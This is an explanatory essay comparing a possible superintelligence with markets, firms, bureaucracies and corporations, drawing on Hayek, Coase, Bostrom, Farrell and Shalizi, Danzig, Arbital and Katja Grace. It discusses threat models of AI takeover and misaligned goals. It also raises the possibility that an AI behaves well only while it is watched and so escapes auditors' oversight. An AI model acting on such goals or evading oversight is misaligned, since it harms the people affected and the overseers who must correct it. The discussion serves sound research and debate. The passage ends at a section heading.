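# Could a superintelligence out-think markets and institutions? Comparing AI with market forces

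## What markets, firms, bureaucracies and AI systems do when they solve problems

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. None has been built, so many people who try to predict what one would be like compare it to institutions. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that coordinates people, such as a firm, a bureaucracy, a court or a market. No single person could design a modern airliner or supply a large city with bread, but institutions do both. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists several ways a group might out-think an individual. The first and simplest is getting more work done, as when a big accounting firm gets through more accounts than one accountant.

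How much we can learn from comparing these systems depends on what they do when they face a problem. A metal shortage is a good test case because markets, governments and computer programs have all had to deal with one.

### A shortage of metal

Suppose a large copper mine floods. Its customers still have orders to fill, so they bid for copper elsewhere and the price rises. A radiator maker on another continent, who hasn't heard about the flood, sees that copper costs more and switches some models to aluminium. Plumbers fit plastic pipe, scrap dealers start stripping old cable, and a mining company reopens a seam that lost money last year. The economist Hayek (1945) gave the same example using tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, and traced the effects to tin's substitutes and the substitutes for those. He was impressed by how little anyone had to know. The radiator maker should use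 less copper whether a mine has failed or a new use for the metal has turned up, so he doesn't need to know which happened. Economists use the term "market forces" for the joint effect of prices, profit, loss and competition on what gets made and which firms survive. A firm that keeps using copper as if it were cheap loses money and may eventually close.

The price of copper helps move it to where it is worth most. If one more tonne is worth $12,000 to the radiator maker and $9,000 to a wire maker, moving a tonne from the wire maker to the radiator maker gains $3,000. Such gains run out only when one more tonne is worth the same to everyone still using copper. Let user *i* receive *x*ᵢ tonnes and value them at *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). The total value of a fixed supply is greatest only if *v*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ for every user who gets any copper, where *v*ᵢ′ is the value of one more tonne to that user and λ is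 the same for all of them. In an ideal market the price is λ, and nobody has to calculate it, because each firm buys until another tonne is no longer worth the money. Hayek accepted that a planner who had all the facts would need a similar index for every scarce material. But "worth" here means what a buyer will pay, so a poor clinic counts for less than a rich jeweller. Hayek also granted that the price mechanism works less well as prices grow rigid.

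In 1942 the United States government faced a shortage of copper, steel and aluminium. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime agencies, reports that the armed services and other claimants had drawn up programmes for that year worth about $60 billion, while estimated capacity was about $40 billion. One agency controlled prices and another, the War Production Board, controlled materials, so the price of copper could not determine who got it. The Board first gave priority to military orders, but so many orders had priority that production lines stopped for lack of metal. It then tried deciding plant by plant how much each manufacturer could have, which large industrialists and the Army attacked as unworkable. In November 1942 it announced that it would instead ration the three metals through the agencies that placed the orders.

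The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) describes the procedure in detail. A tank manufacturer, for example, prepares a bill of materials listing each metal by code number, the weight in the finished parts, the extra weight lost to scrap and rejects, and the months between delivery of the metal and completion of the tank. The Army adds up the bills for everything it has ordered and submits the total. A committee divides the expected supply among the Army, the Navy and the other claimants. Each agency divides its allotment among its main contractors, who pass portions to their subcontractors. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) reported that by the summer of 1943 there were fourteen claimant agencies and allotments were quarterly.

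Paperwork on this scale needs categories that leave out detail. When the differences between models of a part hardly affected the weight of metal, the Board accepted one "prototype" bill of materials for all of them. This is coarse-graining, which means summarizing a complex situation by dropping most of its detail so that it can be handled. A price is also a coarse-grained summary. It leaves out the reasons for a shortage but keeps a measure of how badly buyers want the metal, whereas the bill of materials recorded weights and dates but not how easily the maker could have managed with less.

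Supply officers also faced no penalty for asking for too much. *Full Tide of War* describes officers who overstated their needs and set delivery dates far too early. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for eighteen months while the Navy was short of escort vessels. The Board's staff had to check these claims and cut them back, whereas a rising price leads buyers to cut back on their own. The history still calls the wartime controls an "extraordinary success". It is the government's account of its own work, but it openly describes failures, including a scheme for tracking components that the Board abandoned in February 1944 because it required too much paperwork.

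To solve the copper problem with an AI, someone has to give it a goal, perhaps to keep forty factories running at the lowest cost, and data on stocks, orders, prices and shipping times. From the data, the system learns a model of which outcomes tend to follow which actions, then looks for actions that make the desired result likely. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes this as modelling P(*Y*|*X*), the chance of outcome *Y* given action *X*, and selecting an *X* that makes *Y* probable. The system might simulate a hundred thousand delivery schedules, conclude that three of the factories can run on aluminium for a month, order the change, and correct its model if one of them can't.

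Companies already run narrower programs of this type. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, describes firms that direct fleets of cars and allocate work in data centres by solving planning problems with millions of variables. If the goal given to such a program leaves out wear on the machines, its schedule will wear them out. The program will also fail to account for anything that was never recorded, such as a spare coil of copper that a foreman keeps under a bench. This is a small instance of the knowledge problem, Hayek's claim that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among people and cannot be handed to one planner.

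### Why there are firms at all

The market, the Board and the program all optimise, meaning they search among possible actions or designs for ones that score well by some standard. In the market the standard is profit, and thousands of firms search separately. The Board judged options by an approved war programme and searched by committee. The program uses a numerical score and searches by computation.

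Gwern calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares the offers that people bring to it, but somebody has to think of switching to aluminium before the market can reward the idea. That person usually works in a firm, where an employer, rather than prices, directs the work. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a workman moves between departments because his employer tells him to, not because relative prices have changed. He asked why people spend most of the working day under orders if prices coordinate production so well. His answer was that using the price mechanism is costly, because buyers and sellers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the details can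 wait until the employer knows what is needed. Firms therefore plan where planning is cheaper than trading, and Coase wrote that a competitive system has an "optimum" amount of planning. He distinguished this from state planning, which a government imposes on industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily and can lose out to the open market if they plan badly.

Comparing AI with "the market" is complicated because a market economy is a mixture, in which firms do a great deal of central planning internally but face a test of profit and loss. An AI could become a better planner inside one firm long before it replaced anything larger.

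### Kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds, and the copper shortage illustrates how they differ.

EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works far more quickly. It would make a copper planner's year of decisions in a morning, but the decisions would be much the same. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller minds. It might put one planner on every factory in the world and have them all confer. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires the whole to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This excludes today's firms and today's economy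 by definition, since they are among the systems to be outstripped. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It might solve the copper problem with a conductor that no metallurgist had thought of looking for.

Making one worker faster has a different effect from adding more workers. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. How much extra workers help depends on the task's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The guide also reports Bostrom's view that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could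 eventually build the other two, so they differ much less in what they could eventually achieve than in what they can do directly.

Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns how quickly it might arrive. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point in this process after which, as *Superintelligence 6* explains, most of the input to further growth in intelligence comes from the AI itself. In a local intelligence explosion, one project's abilities would rise very fast while the rest of the world lagged, whereas in a distributed one, the whole economy of AI systems would improve together. Which happens depends a good deal on spillover, the spread of one project's improvements to others through sale, publication, copying or staff moves.

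Any such process would start from an already high level of ability. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. The evaluation group METR says capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

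### Three questions that people run together

When someone asks whether a superintelligence could beat the market, the question may be about forecasting, about running things, or about growth.

To forecast better than market prices, an AI would need to see errors in them that the traders together had missed. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates are wrong. Those estimates can still be wrong. The copper price may fall by a fifth next month, but if you had a reliable way of knowing that today, traders with more money would too, and their selling would already have lowered the price. Arbital's main example is the share prices of large American companies, where anyone who believes they can repeatedly foresee 10% moves over a month is mistaken.

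Whether an AI could allocate resources better than markets do is a separate question. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better plan for its goals than the one it chose. Modern chess programs are instrumentally efficient relative to ordinary players, so when a program's move looks foolish, it is sensible to conclude that the player has missed something. Arbital finds no counterpart in asset markets, because a price does not choose among strategies. Nobody can put money into a market and get back the best possible design for a nuclear plant. Instrumental efficiency, like efficiency in prediction, is a high standard. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the safety problem does not change in character when a system becomes "smarter in every way", and neither does the system's economic value. That seems right, since an AI could transform the copper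 trade even if a good engineer still caught it making occasional mistakes.

The question about growth is whether an AI, or the project that owns it, could gain ability faster than the whole economy. It would have to outpace the combined progress of every firm and laboratory, including those that can buy or copy what the project has made.

Predicting well, controlling resources and becoming more capable are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a navigation service that finds better routes than any human could but controls no traffic lights. A copper forecaster might similarly be right about next month's price but unable to open a mine. The War Production Board directed most of a continent's metal, but relied on forecasts of need that its own staff had to keep cutting. A data-centre scheduler can allocate work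 very well for years without becoming more capable, while an AI whose abilities doubled every month might start so far behind that traders still beat it for some time. That gap would close if the doubling continued, which is why people who expect very fast growth tend to treat the questions of prediction and control as settled. However, they still need an argument for expecting that growth.

Some writers hold that corporations, markets and bureaucracies are already inhuman intelligences, and that a superintelligent AI would be another of the same kind. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* disagrees, arguing that a corporation thinks no faster than its staff, cannot redesign their brains, and is a poor guide to a machine with neither limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that a single AI could improve itself until it outgrew the world economy. The economist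 Robin Hanson replied that the gains would come from many sources and spread among many owners. Followers of Hayek doubt that any single system, however intelligent, could gather the knowledge that prices carry. Gwern sees a more limited role for markets, as a slow but reliable check on faster planners that may be confidently wrong.

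## The view that markets and bureaucracies are already inhuman intelligences

People who expect a superintelligence often speak of a coming "Singularity", a burst of technological change so great that nobody living before it could foresee life afterwards. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the Singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

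Shalizi argues that the things people expect of a Singularity have already happened. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead. Old limits of distance and time gave way. The expected "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control" already exist as the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy. In Shalizi's account, they keep expanding to take in more of the world, and they treat men and women "like straw dogs", even those whose minds and bodies make up the systems.

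Shalizi introduces this as a "semi-crank pet notion" in a post of only a few paragraphs. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives the history in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). Before modern times, people mostly traded with neighbours and obeyed a squire they knew. That suited human brains, but personal ties cannot gather the general knowledge that big projects need, and people in villages twenty miles apart might have been unable to work together. National markets, state bureaucracies and mass democracy overcame this with impersonal summaries such as prices, official categories and opinion polls. No individual can follow how the whole system works. Anyone who loses a job to a distant change in prices, or whom a clerk puts in the wrong category, has nobody to reason with.

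The likeness between organisations and computer programs also goes back to the beginnings of AI. A later post by Shalizi, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), retells how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran their early AI program, the Logic Theorist, on people in January 1956 while they were still waiting for their computer. Simon's wife, his three children, the youngest aged nine, and some graduate students each took a card that held one step of the program or one part of its memory, and did what the card said whenever the step above called for it. Together they proved theorems in logic.

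Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, extended the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. An internet meme had drawn these models as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, hiding behind a friendly mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled against their makers, and many people who shared the meme feared that AI would do the same. Farrell and Shalizi answered that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. In his own longer version, Farrell writes that machine-learning systems won't rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

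Neither of them thinks a market is intelligent in the ordinary sense. Shalizi calls these systems "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". The claim is that markets, government offices and language models all condense more human knowledge than any person could hold into something people can use.

### What a grain grade leaves out

Markets and bureaucracies rely on coarse-graining, as the War Production Board did with its "prototype" bills of materials. Farrell and Shalizi take their clearest example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. Wheat varies from farm to farm, so a buyer has to inspect it to know what he is getting. A national market is hard to run when every sale needs an inspection, so the grain trade defined a few broad grades. Once a load had a grade, buyers could trade the grade without seeing the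 load, and honest traders gained from knowing what they were buying.

The grades also let the owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that store the crop, profit by mixing wheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors score wheat out of 100. Wheat that scores 60 or more is Grade 2 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, and wheat that scores 40 to 59 is Grade 3 and sells for $0.90. An elevator owner buys 1,000 bushels that score 70 and 1,000 that score 50, and pays $1,900. Mixed together they score 60, so he sells all 2,000 bushels as Grade 2 for $2,000 and makes $100 without improving the wheat. If the price had risen in a straight line with the score, the mixture would have been worth exactly what he paid. He profits because the grades ignore differences in quality within each grade. The farmer whose wheat scored 70 got nothing for the ten points above the cutoff, which the elevator owner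 used to raise another farmer's wheat to Grade 2.

The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a scheme that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that we should ask what information any such system, including AI, loses and who gains from the loss.

A language model is a coarse-grained summary of the text it learned from. Its training rewards being right on average, so it tends to do worst in rare situations, which harms people whose circumstances seldom appear in the data. A farmer could at least find out where the line between two grades lay, but even a language model's developers often can't tell which distinctions it ignores, so the loss is harder to correct or even complain about.

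### Supervising a machine like a junior official

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, uses the word "intelligence" more readily. Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, groups the three systems together because each reduces the world to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and finds patterns in them without understanding causes. The astronomer Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses but didn't know why, and Newton later explained it. Danzig argues that markets, junior officials and machines can find patterns as Kepler did, but that only human thought can explain them as Newton did. AI's recent mathematical proofs make that claim much harder to defend, though Danzig's practical advice doesn't depend on it.

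The advice is based on which fears about the older systems lasted. People once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Danzig quotes, described the birth of the market system as an "agony" that ran from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth. Hardly anyone now objects to either for being artificial, and Danzig expects this objection to machines to fade too.

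Complaints about opacity have lasted longer, though they depend on who is complaining. Drivers are content not to know how an automatic gearbox works. Someone misjudged by a tax office is angry mainly at being misunderstood, and less at not knowing how the office works. Regulators do need to see how institutions work internally, and their powers tend to grow after disasters, as they did in the United States after the 1929 stock market crash and the 2008 financial crisis.

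Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, approve it, and afterwards check only for wear. Danzig thinks this is a bad fit for machines that keep changing and meet situations nobody planned for. Junior officials also have to pass tests at the start, but their employer then keeps watching them, audits their files, and expands or withdraws their authority based on their record. Danzig would treat AI the same way, testing it for as long as it is in use and always keeping its power conditional.

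This advice is sensible for a system whose work its supervisors can judge. A manager can audit a clerk because the manager understands the clerk's job, but auditors could not count on understanding the work of an AI far more capable than they are. A clever clerk may also behave well only until probation ends. Danzig also grants that societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries and will have much less time to do so with machines.

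Danzig responds to fears of a superintelligence by arguing that intelligence is useless without information. A machine would need a great deal of data about people to control them, and so far machines have depended on markets and bureaucracies to collect it. But Danzig expects that dependence to weaken as more devices go online and simulations improve. If so, the strongest systems would be the least limited by a shortage of data.

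### Whether AI could perfect a bureaucracy

If bureaucracies and AI systems both process information, AI might do a bureaucracy's job better. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. The paper starts from the work of Simon, a leading theorist of administration who also helped invent the Logic Theorist. Simon explained the shape of organisations by the limits of the people in them. An official can consider only a few options, forgets things and runs out of time.

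AGI would loosen those limits, and Bullock and colleagues describe two ways a government might use it. It could replace an agency with a "single, vast, AGI system" that copies itself as work comes in and shares information among the copies. Or it could keep the hierarchy of offices that the sociologist Max Weber described and staff it with AI agents, which would work faster, more predictably and with less emotion than people.

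Their example from the American tax authority shows the appeal. The agency audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rule-based program to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could allow for small discrepancies and audit the complicated returns of the rich.

Farrell and Shalizi, answering this paper directly, say that it misdescribes what officials do. They borrow Simon's case of the War Production Board, which had to weigh the war effort against civilian needs without a common measure for the two. Suppose the Board is dividing copper between tanks and farm pumps. A computer can rule out any plan that another plan beats on both counts. Among the plans that remain, more tanks always means fewer pumps. To choose one, the program has to maximise something like *wT* + (1 − *w*)*P*,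 where *T* and *P* are the numbers of tanks and pumps and *w* is the weight given to tanks. No amount of data about copper determines *w*. In a market, what buyers will pay settles the matter, fairly or not, but the Board had no such measure.

The people at the top also can't set *w* once and leave the rest to their subordinates. Officials at every level meet cases that the plan didn't foresee, rethink the aims as well as the means, and bargain with other offices. An AI that carried out a leader's orders exactly would remove this adjustment along with the delay. Bullock and colleagues themselves give an example of the danger. Tesla's self-driving software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but the police can choose when to enforce the rule. Software made every instance visible to the regulator, and a recall followed in 2022.

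Better technology doesn't stop people from gaming the system. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have manipulated the growth figures in response. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders relied on reports written by a language model instead, their subordinates would start doctoring the documents the model reads. They also point out that a human official can learn from an unusual case what a rule is for, whereas a trained classifier applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with high confidence.

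The argument about trade-offs is right that no calculation can produce *w*, but this is as true for human officials as it is for an AI. Officials arrive at their weights through argument, habit and compromise, and an AI might do this as well as they do. Farrell and Shalizi make the stronger point that without an agreed score, nobody can measure how well a system balances such goals or train it to do better. Yet governments promote judges and administrators without such a score, and can sometimes tell good ones from bad ones. Bullock and colleagues also imagine personal AI agents that bargain on behalf of each citizen. The weights would then come from the people affected, though somebody would still have to decide how much each citizen's claim counts.

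So no bureaucracy can be perfect, but the tax example suggests that AI might still run one better than people do. But Bullock and colleagues fear that such systems could pursue the wrong goals, work in ways nobody can inspect, or give very few people control, and that a model shared by many agencies could make the same harmful decision in all of them. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be harder to control than its supporters hope and its critics fear.

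### From living with markets to living with AI

People learned to live with markets and bureaucracies they once found monstrous, but this history offers limited reassurance that they will learn to live with AI. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that libel laws, deposit insurance and securities regulators tempered the effects of print, markets and the state, but only because people worked long and hard to create them.

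The older systems also need people in a way that AI may not. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi remarks in passing that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas language models take in what human beings have produced. This difference matters because workers can strike and clerks can refuse an order. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states have always relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and this reliance may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. Where a state doesn't need to tax its people, they take less part in politics, and it can use its wealth to keep the elites and the army loyal. If AI did most of the work and brought in most of the revenue, ordinary citizens would lose much of the leverage that has made bureaucracies bearable.

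Shalizi chose the word "drive" for the way markets and bureaucracies expand because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human. A market may spread across a continent, but it doesn't work out that a new law would stop it and try to block the law, whereas an AI agent might. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield (2025) describes agents that could soon plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little human oversight. The strongest systems now often finish day-long software tasks, which usually involve trying a plan, seeing it fail and trying another. Developers build agents by machine learning, which leaves their goals obscure, and Hadfield concludes that although they are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

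Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of language models as agents in the making, and Farrell and colleagues hold that more data and computing power won't turn them into agents. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* gives the technical reasoning. A language model estimates P(continuation | prompt), the probability of each possible continuation given the words so far, and answers by sampling from that distribution. If you tell it to be an agent, you get the kind of text that tends to follow a description of an agent. On this account it has no beliefs or desires, and not even a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one. Shalizi thinks worrying about such a system running out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

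This is a good description of a model trained only to match text. But developers now usually also train models by reward, which makes high-scoring results more probable whether or not anyone has written anything like them. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training can pull a model away from the distribution of its source text, and thinks the possibilities are "huge". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives an example from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo found its famous "Move 37" by playing against itself, and estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo wasn't a language model, but it shows that a program trained on results can go beyond anything its human sources contain.

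Farrell and Shalizi also contradict Hadfield on whether these systems optimise. They say that an optimiser adjusts the model during training but the finished model isn't one, and that models tend to become incoherent as they reason at length. If that is right, an agent's failures will look more like confusion than the pursuit of an alien aim. But a system that can keep to a goal through a day's programming is already coherent enough to do deliberately what a market does without any intent. Like a chess program, it can pursue a goal without having desires.

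The comparison with markets therefore fits a language model best when people use the model to consult what others have written. It fits much less well once someone gives the model a goal, tools and time to work. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle and treat them as a separate question. In March 2025 they judged AI systems "very far" from the human ability to explore the world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. AI has since become much better at testing and revising ideas, so anyone who argues from markets to AI now has to address agents too.

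## The view that corporations are a poor guide to a superintelligence

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with systems that have no aims of their own. A corporation does seem to have an aim, usually profit, and pursues it with more skill and money than any one person could. Pursuing profit sometimes harms other people. Some writers therefore call the corporation a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, and add that we have long lived with such things. Critics of big business conclude that companies are the real danger. Others conclude that AI can't be so dangerous, since companies have mostly made us richer.

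In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation fits this definition because it takes in reports and sales figures, and acts by signing contracts, spending money and suing people. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the heads of its staff. In 1985 Apple dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs. Kuipers takes this as evidence that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, since otherwise it could not have dismissed him. Managers at Apple settled the matter through office politics, and Kuipers compares them to neurons, which also compete until one signal wins.

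A corporation can outlive everyone in it, so its wealth can compound for a century or more. Competition also destroys companies that fail to guard their wealth, so the survivors behave as though they had a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. Kuipers thinks the risk of robots taking over is very small. In the bad future he describes, corporations keep people much as people keep chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. He thinks we can avoid this future. American law lets directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can defend the decision as good for shareholders in the long run, so the law doesn't force a company to behave like a psychopath.

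Kuipers concedes that a corporation has no imagination of its own. Apple relied on Jobs to imagine its products, and people rightly make fun of design by committee. Those who reject the comparison give this weakness much more weight than Kuipers does.

### Airliners and Go

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two ability by ability. Its example of a superintelligence is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is clever enough to do it.

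| Property | A large corporation | The imagined superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into many parts | Far better than any individual | Better still, because less gets lost in communication |
| Strategy | About as good as its best strategist, and often worse | Could use tactics that no human has thought of |
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Could think and act before people can react |
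| Copying | Has to hire more people, who then have to explain things to each other | Can run more copies of itself as it gets more computing power |
| Unity of purpose | Staff have their own careers, fears and consciences | Every copy has the same goal |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise, but can't alter the brains that do its thinking | Could rewrite its own methods of thinking |
| Epistemic efficiency | Lacks it, except perhaps on a few narrow questions | Could have it |
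| Instrumental efficiency | Lacks it, since outsiders can often see a better strategy | Could have it |

Designing an airliner can be divided into thousands of smaller jobs, so Boeing can produce a far better one than any single Boeing engineer could. Choosing a move in the board game Go can't be divided that way. In Arbital's example, a company the size of Microsoft that had to win at Go in 2010 could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would then play only about as well as that person and would lose to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a huge team of opponents on the internet. According to Arbital, corporate strategy resembles Go more than it resembles airliner design. If so, corporations are least superhuman at the kind of thinking that would matter most in a conflict with humanity.

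A company can't make its people think faster by hiring more of them. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI risk, points out that no number of people working together could program an operating system in a minute.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches similar conclusions and adds a simple model of how a company comes up with ideas. Each employee suggests a strategy, and the company uses the best one. Suppose the quality of a suggestion follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 suggestions then averages about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. If all eight billion people on Earth sent in a suggestion, the best would still average only about 228, because the gain over a typical idea grows roughly as √(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of people. (Miles quotes smaller gains from a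 simulation, about 25% for a hundred people. That fits a standard deviation nearer 10, but the curve flattens in the same way.)

The model favours companies by assuming that colleagues think independently and that somebody can recognise the best idea on sight. When AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, so a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it. Miles concludes that managers' ability to recognise a good idea limits how clever a company's strategy can be. Companies can get round this limit where testing is practical. A drug firm can learn from a trial that a compound works before anybody knows why, but a company can't run a trial of a ten-year plan.

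Go also shows that the comparison leaves out companies that use AI. A corporation did reach superhuman strength at the game, since Google owned the laboratory that built AlphaGo. Arbital's point still holds, because the strength came from the program and not from Google's staff working together. But a company that uses AI is no longer just a group of people. Miles sets such companies aside to keep the comparison simple, and this simplification leaves out more each year. Anthropic, where AI writes much of the code, is already improving some of the thinking it relies on, which Arbital says corporations hardly ever do.

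Arbital distinguishes a company's efficiency from that of its share price. The price may be efficient, but it often drops just after the company does something stupid, which means that outside investors recognised a mistake the managers had missed. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and Arbital suggests this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Nobody knows a way to pool people's judgement on strategy that works as well as prediction markets do for forecasts. These are fair criticisms of companies, but an AI could also fall short of efficiency in both forecasting and strategy and still be far more capable than any company. The differences in speed and copying matter more, because they could appear well before an AI became that efficient.

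### Whether the argument for AI catastrophe proves too much

Even if corporations are much weaker than a superintelligence would be, the usual argument for AI catastrophe may not depend on the difference. Katja Grace tested this by rewriting the argument with corporations in place of AI, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Grace's version runs roughly as follows:

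1. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Their goals are likely to be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify everything that humans value, and a company that aims only at revenue may do well for years before it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.
3. Corporations with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. They might do it suddenly, through new technology or self-improvement, or gradually, because their greater intelligence brings them more money and power than people have.

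The argument would then imply that corporations will very probably ruin the future, which hardly anyone believes. Corporations cause real problems, but other organised groups of people mostly keep those problems under control. So either the argument is unsound or one of its premises is false of corporations. In the second case, Grace says, anyone who makes the argument about AI should say in the argument how AI differs from corporations. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) repeats the objection in a line, as something that the argument's proponents still have to explain.

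Some replies deny the first premise. Arbital argues that a company doesn't pursue any one goal consistently, because an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution or because life outside work matters more. Kuipers and Miles, however, both think a corporation is enough of an agent for the comparison to make sense. An AI may not be more consistent than a company, either. Farrell and Shalizi think language models tend to become incoherent as they reason at length.

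The second premise looks weaker when applied to companies, because people work in them. Tobacco companies have behaved appallingly, but Arbital says their staff might still refuse to go along with a plan that turned them into paperclips. A company's goals can only get so bad before the people who must carry them out refuse. An AI's training might set a similar limit, but nothing guarantees it. AI Impacts also says it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans.

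Most of Grace's critics deny the third premise. A corporation employs a small fraction of humanity, and its members only partly share its goals, so it loses a lot to poor coordination as it grows. It has no clear way of becoming stronger than everyone else combined, whereas an AI that could copy itself and think faster might have one. This answers the objection, but the argument for catastrophe now depends on how strong the evidence is for particular claims about copying, speed and coordination.

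Grace also doubts that intelligence is what makes humans powerful. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American of this century can order drinks from across the ocean, because he can use other people's discoveries and trade with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would be in the same position. It would add a little to a huge shared stock of knowledge, and its owners would sell its work and keep the money.

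This argument is persuasive about a single AI slightly above human level. It is less persuasive about very many such AIs working together, and Grace accepts that a set of AI systems more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. In a footnote, Grace also makes an exception for work where success depends on the few most capable people, such as solving the hardest problem anyone can solve in mathematics. In such work, an AI that narrowly beats the best human has also overtaken the whole of society. With AI's recent proofs, this has become the normal case in mathematics. It remains an exception for work such as building bombs or running a mine, where most of the effort goes into things other than thinking.

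Finally, some people accept the argument about corporations. A reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* thought it obvious that some corporations could threaten humanity's survival "if left unchecked", though another had never heard much worry about companies outside AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, says that companies are the wrong example because the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people, with disastrous results. Governments also keep companies weak and would never let one have nuclear weapons. The reply doesn't claim that this settles the matter, since no government has ever ruled everybody and none seems to last for ever. But if companies are safe mainly because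 governments control them, we can infer little from their good record about an AI that nothing more powerful controls.

### What restrains a corporation

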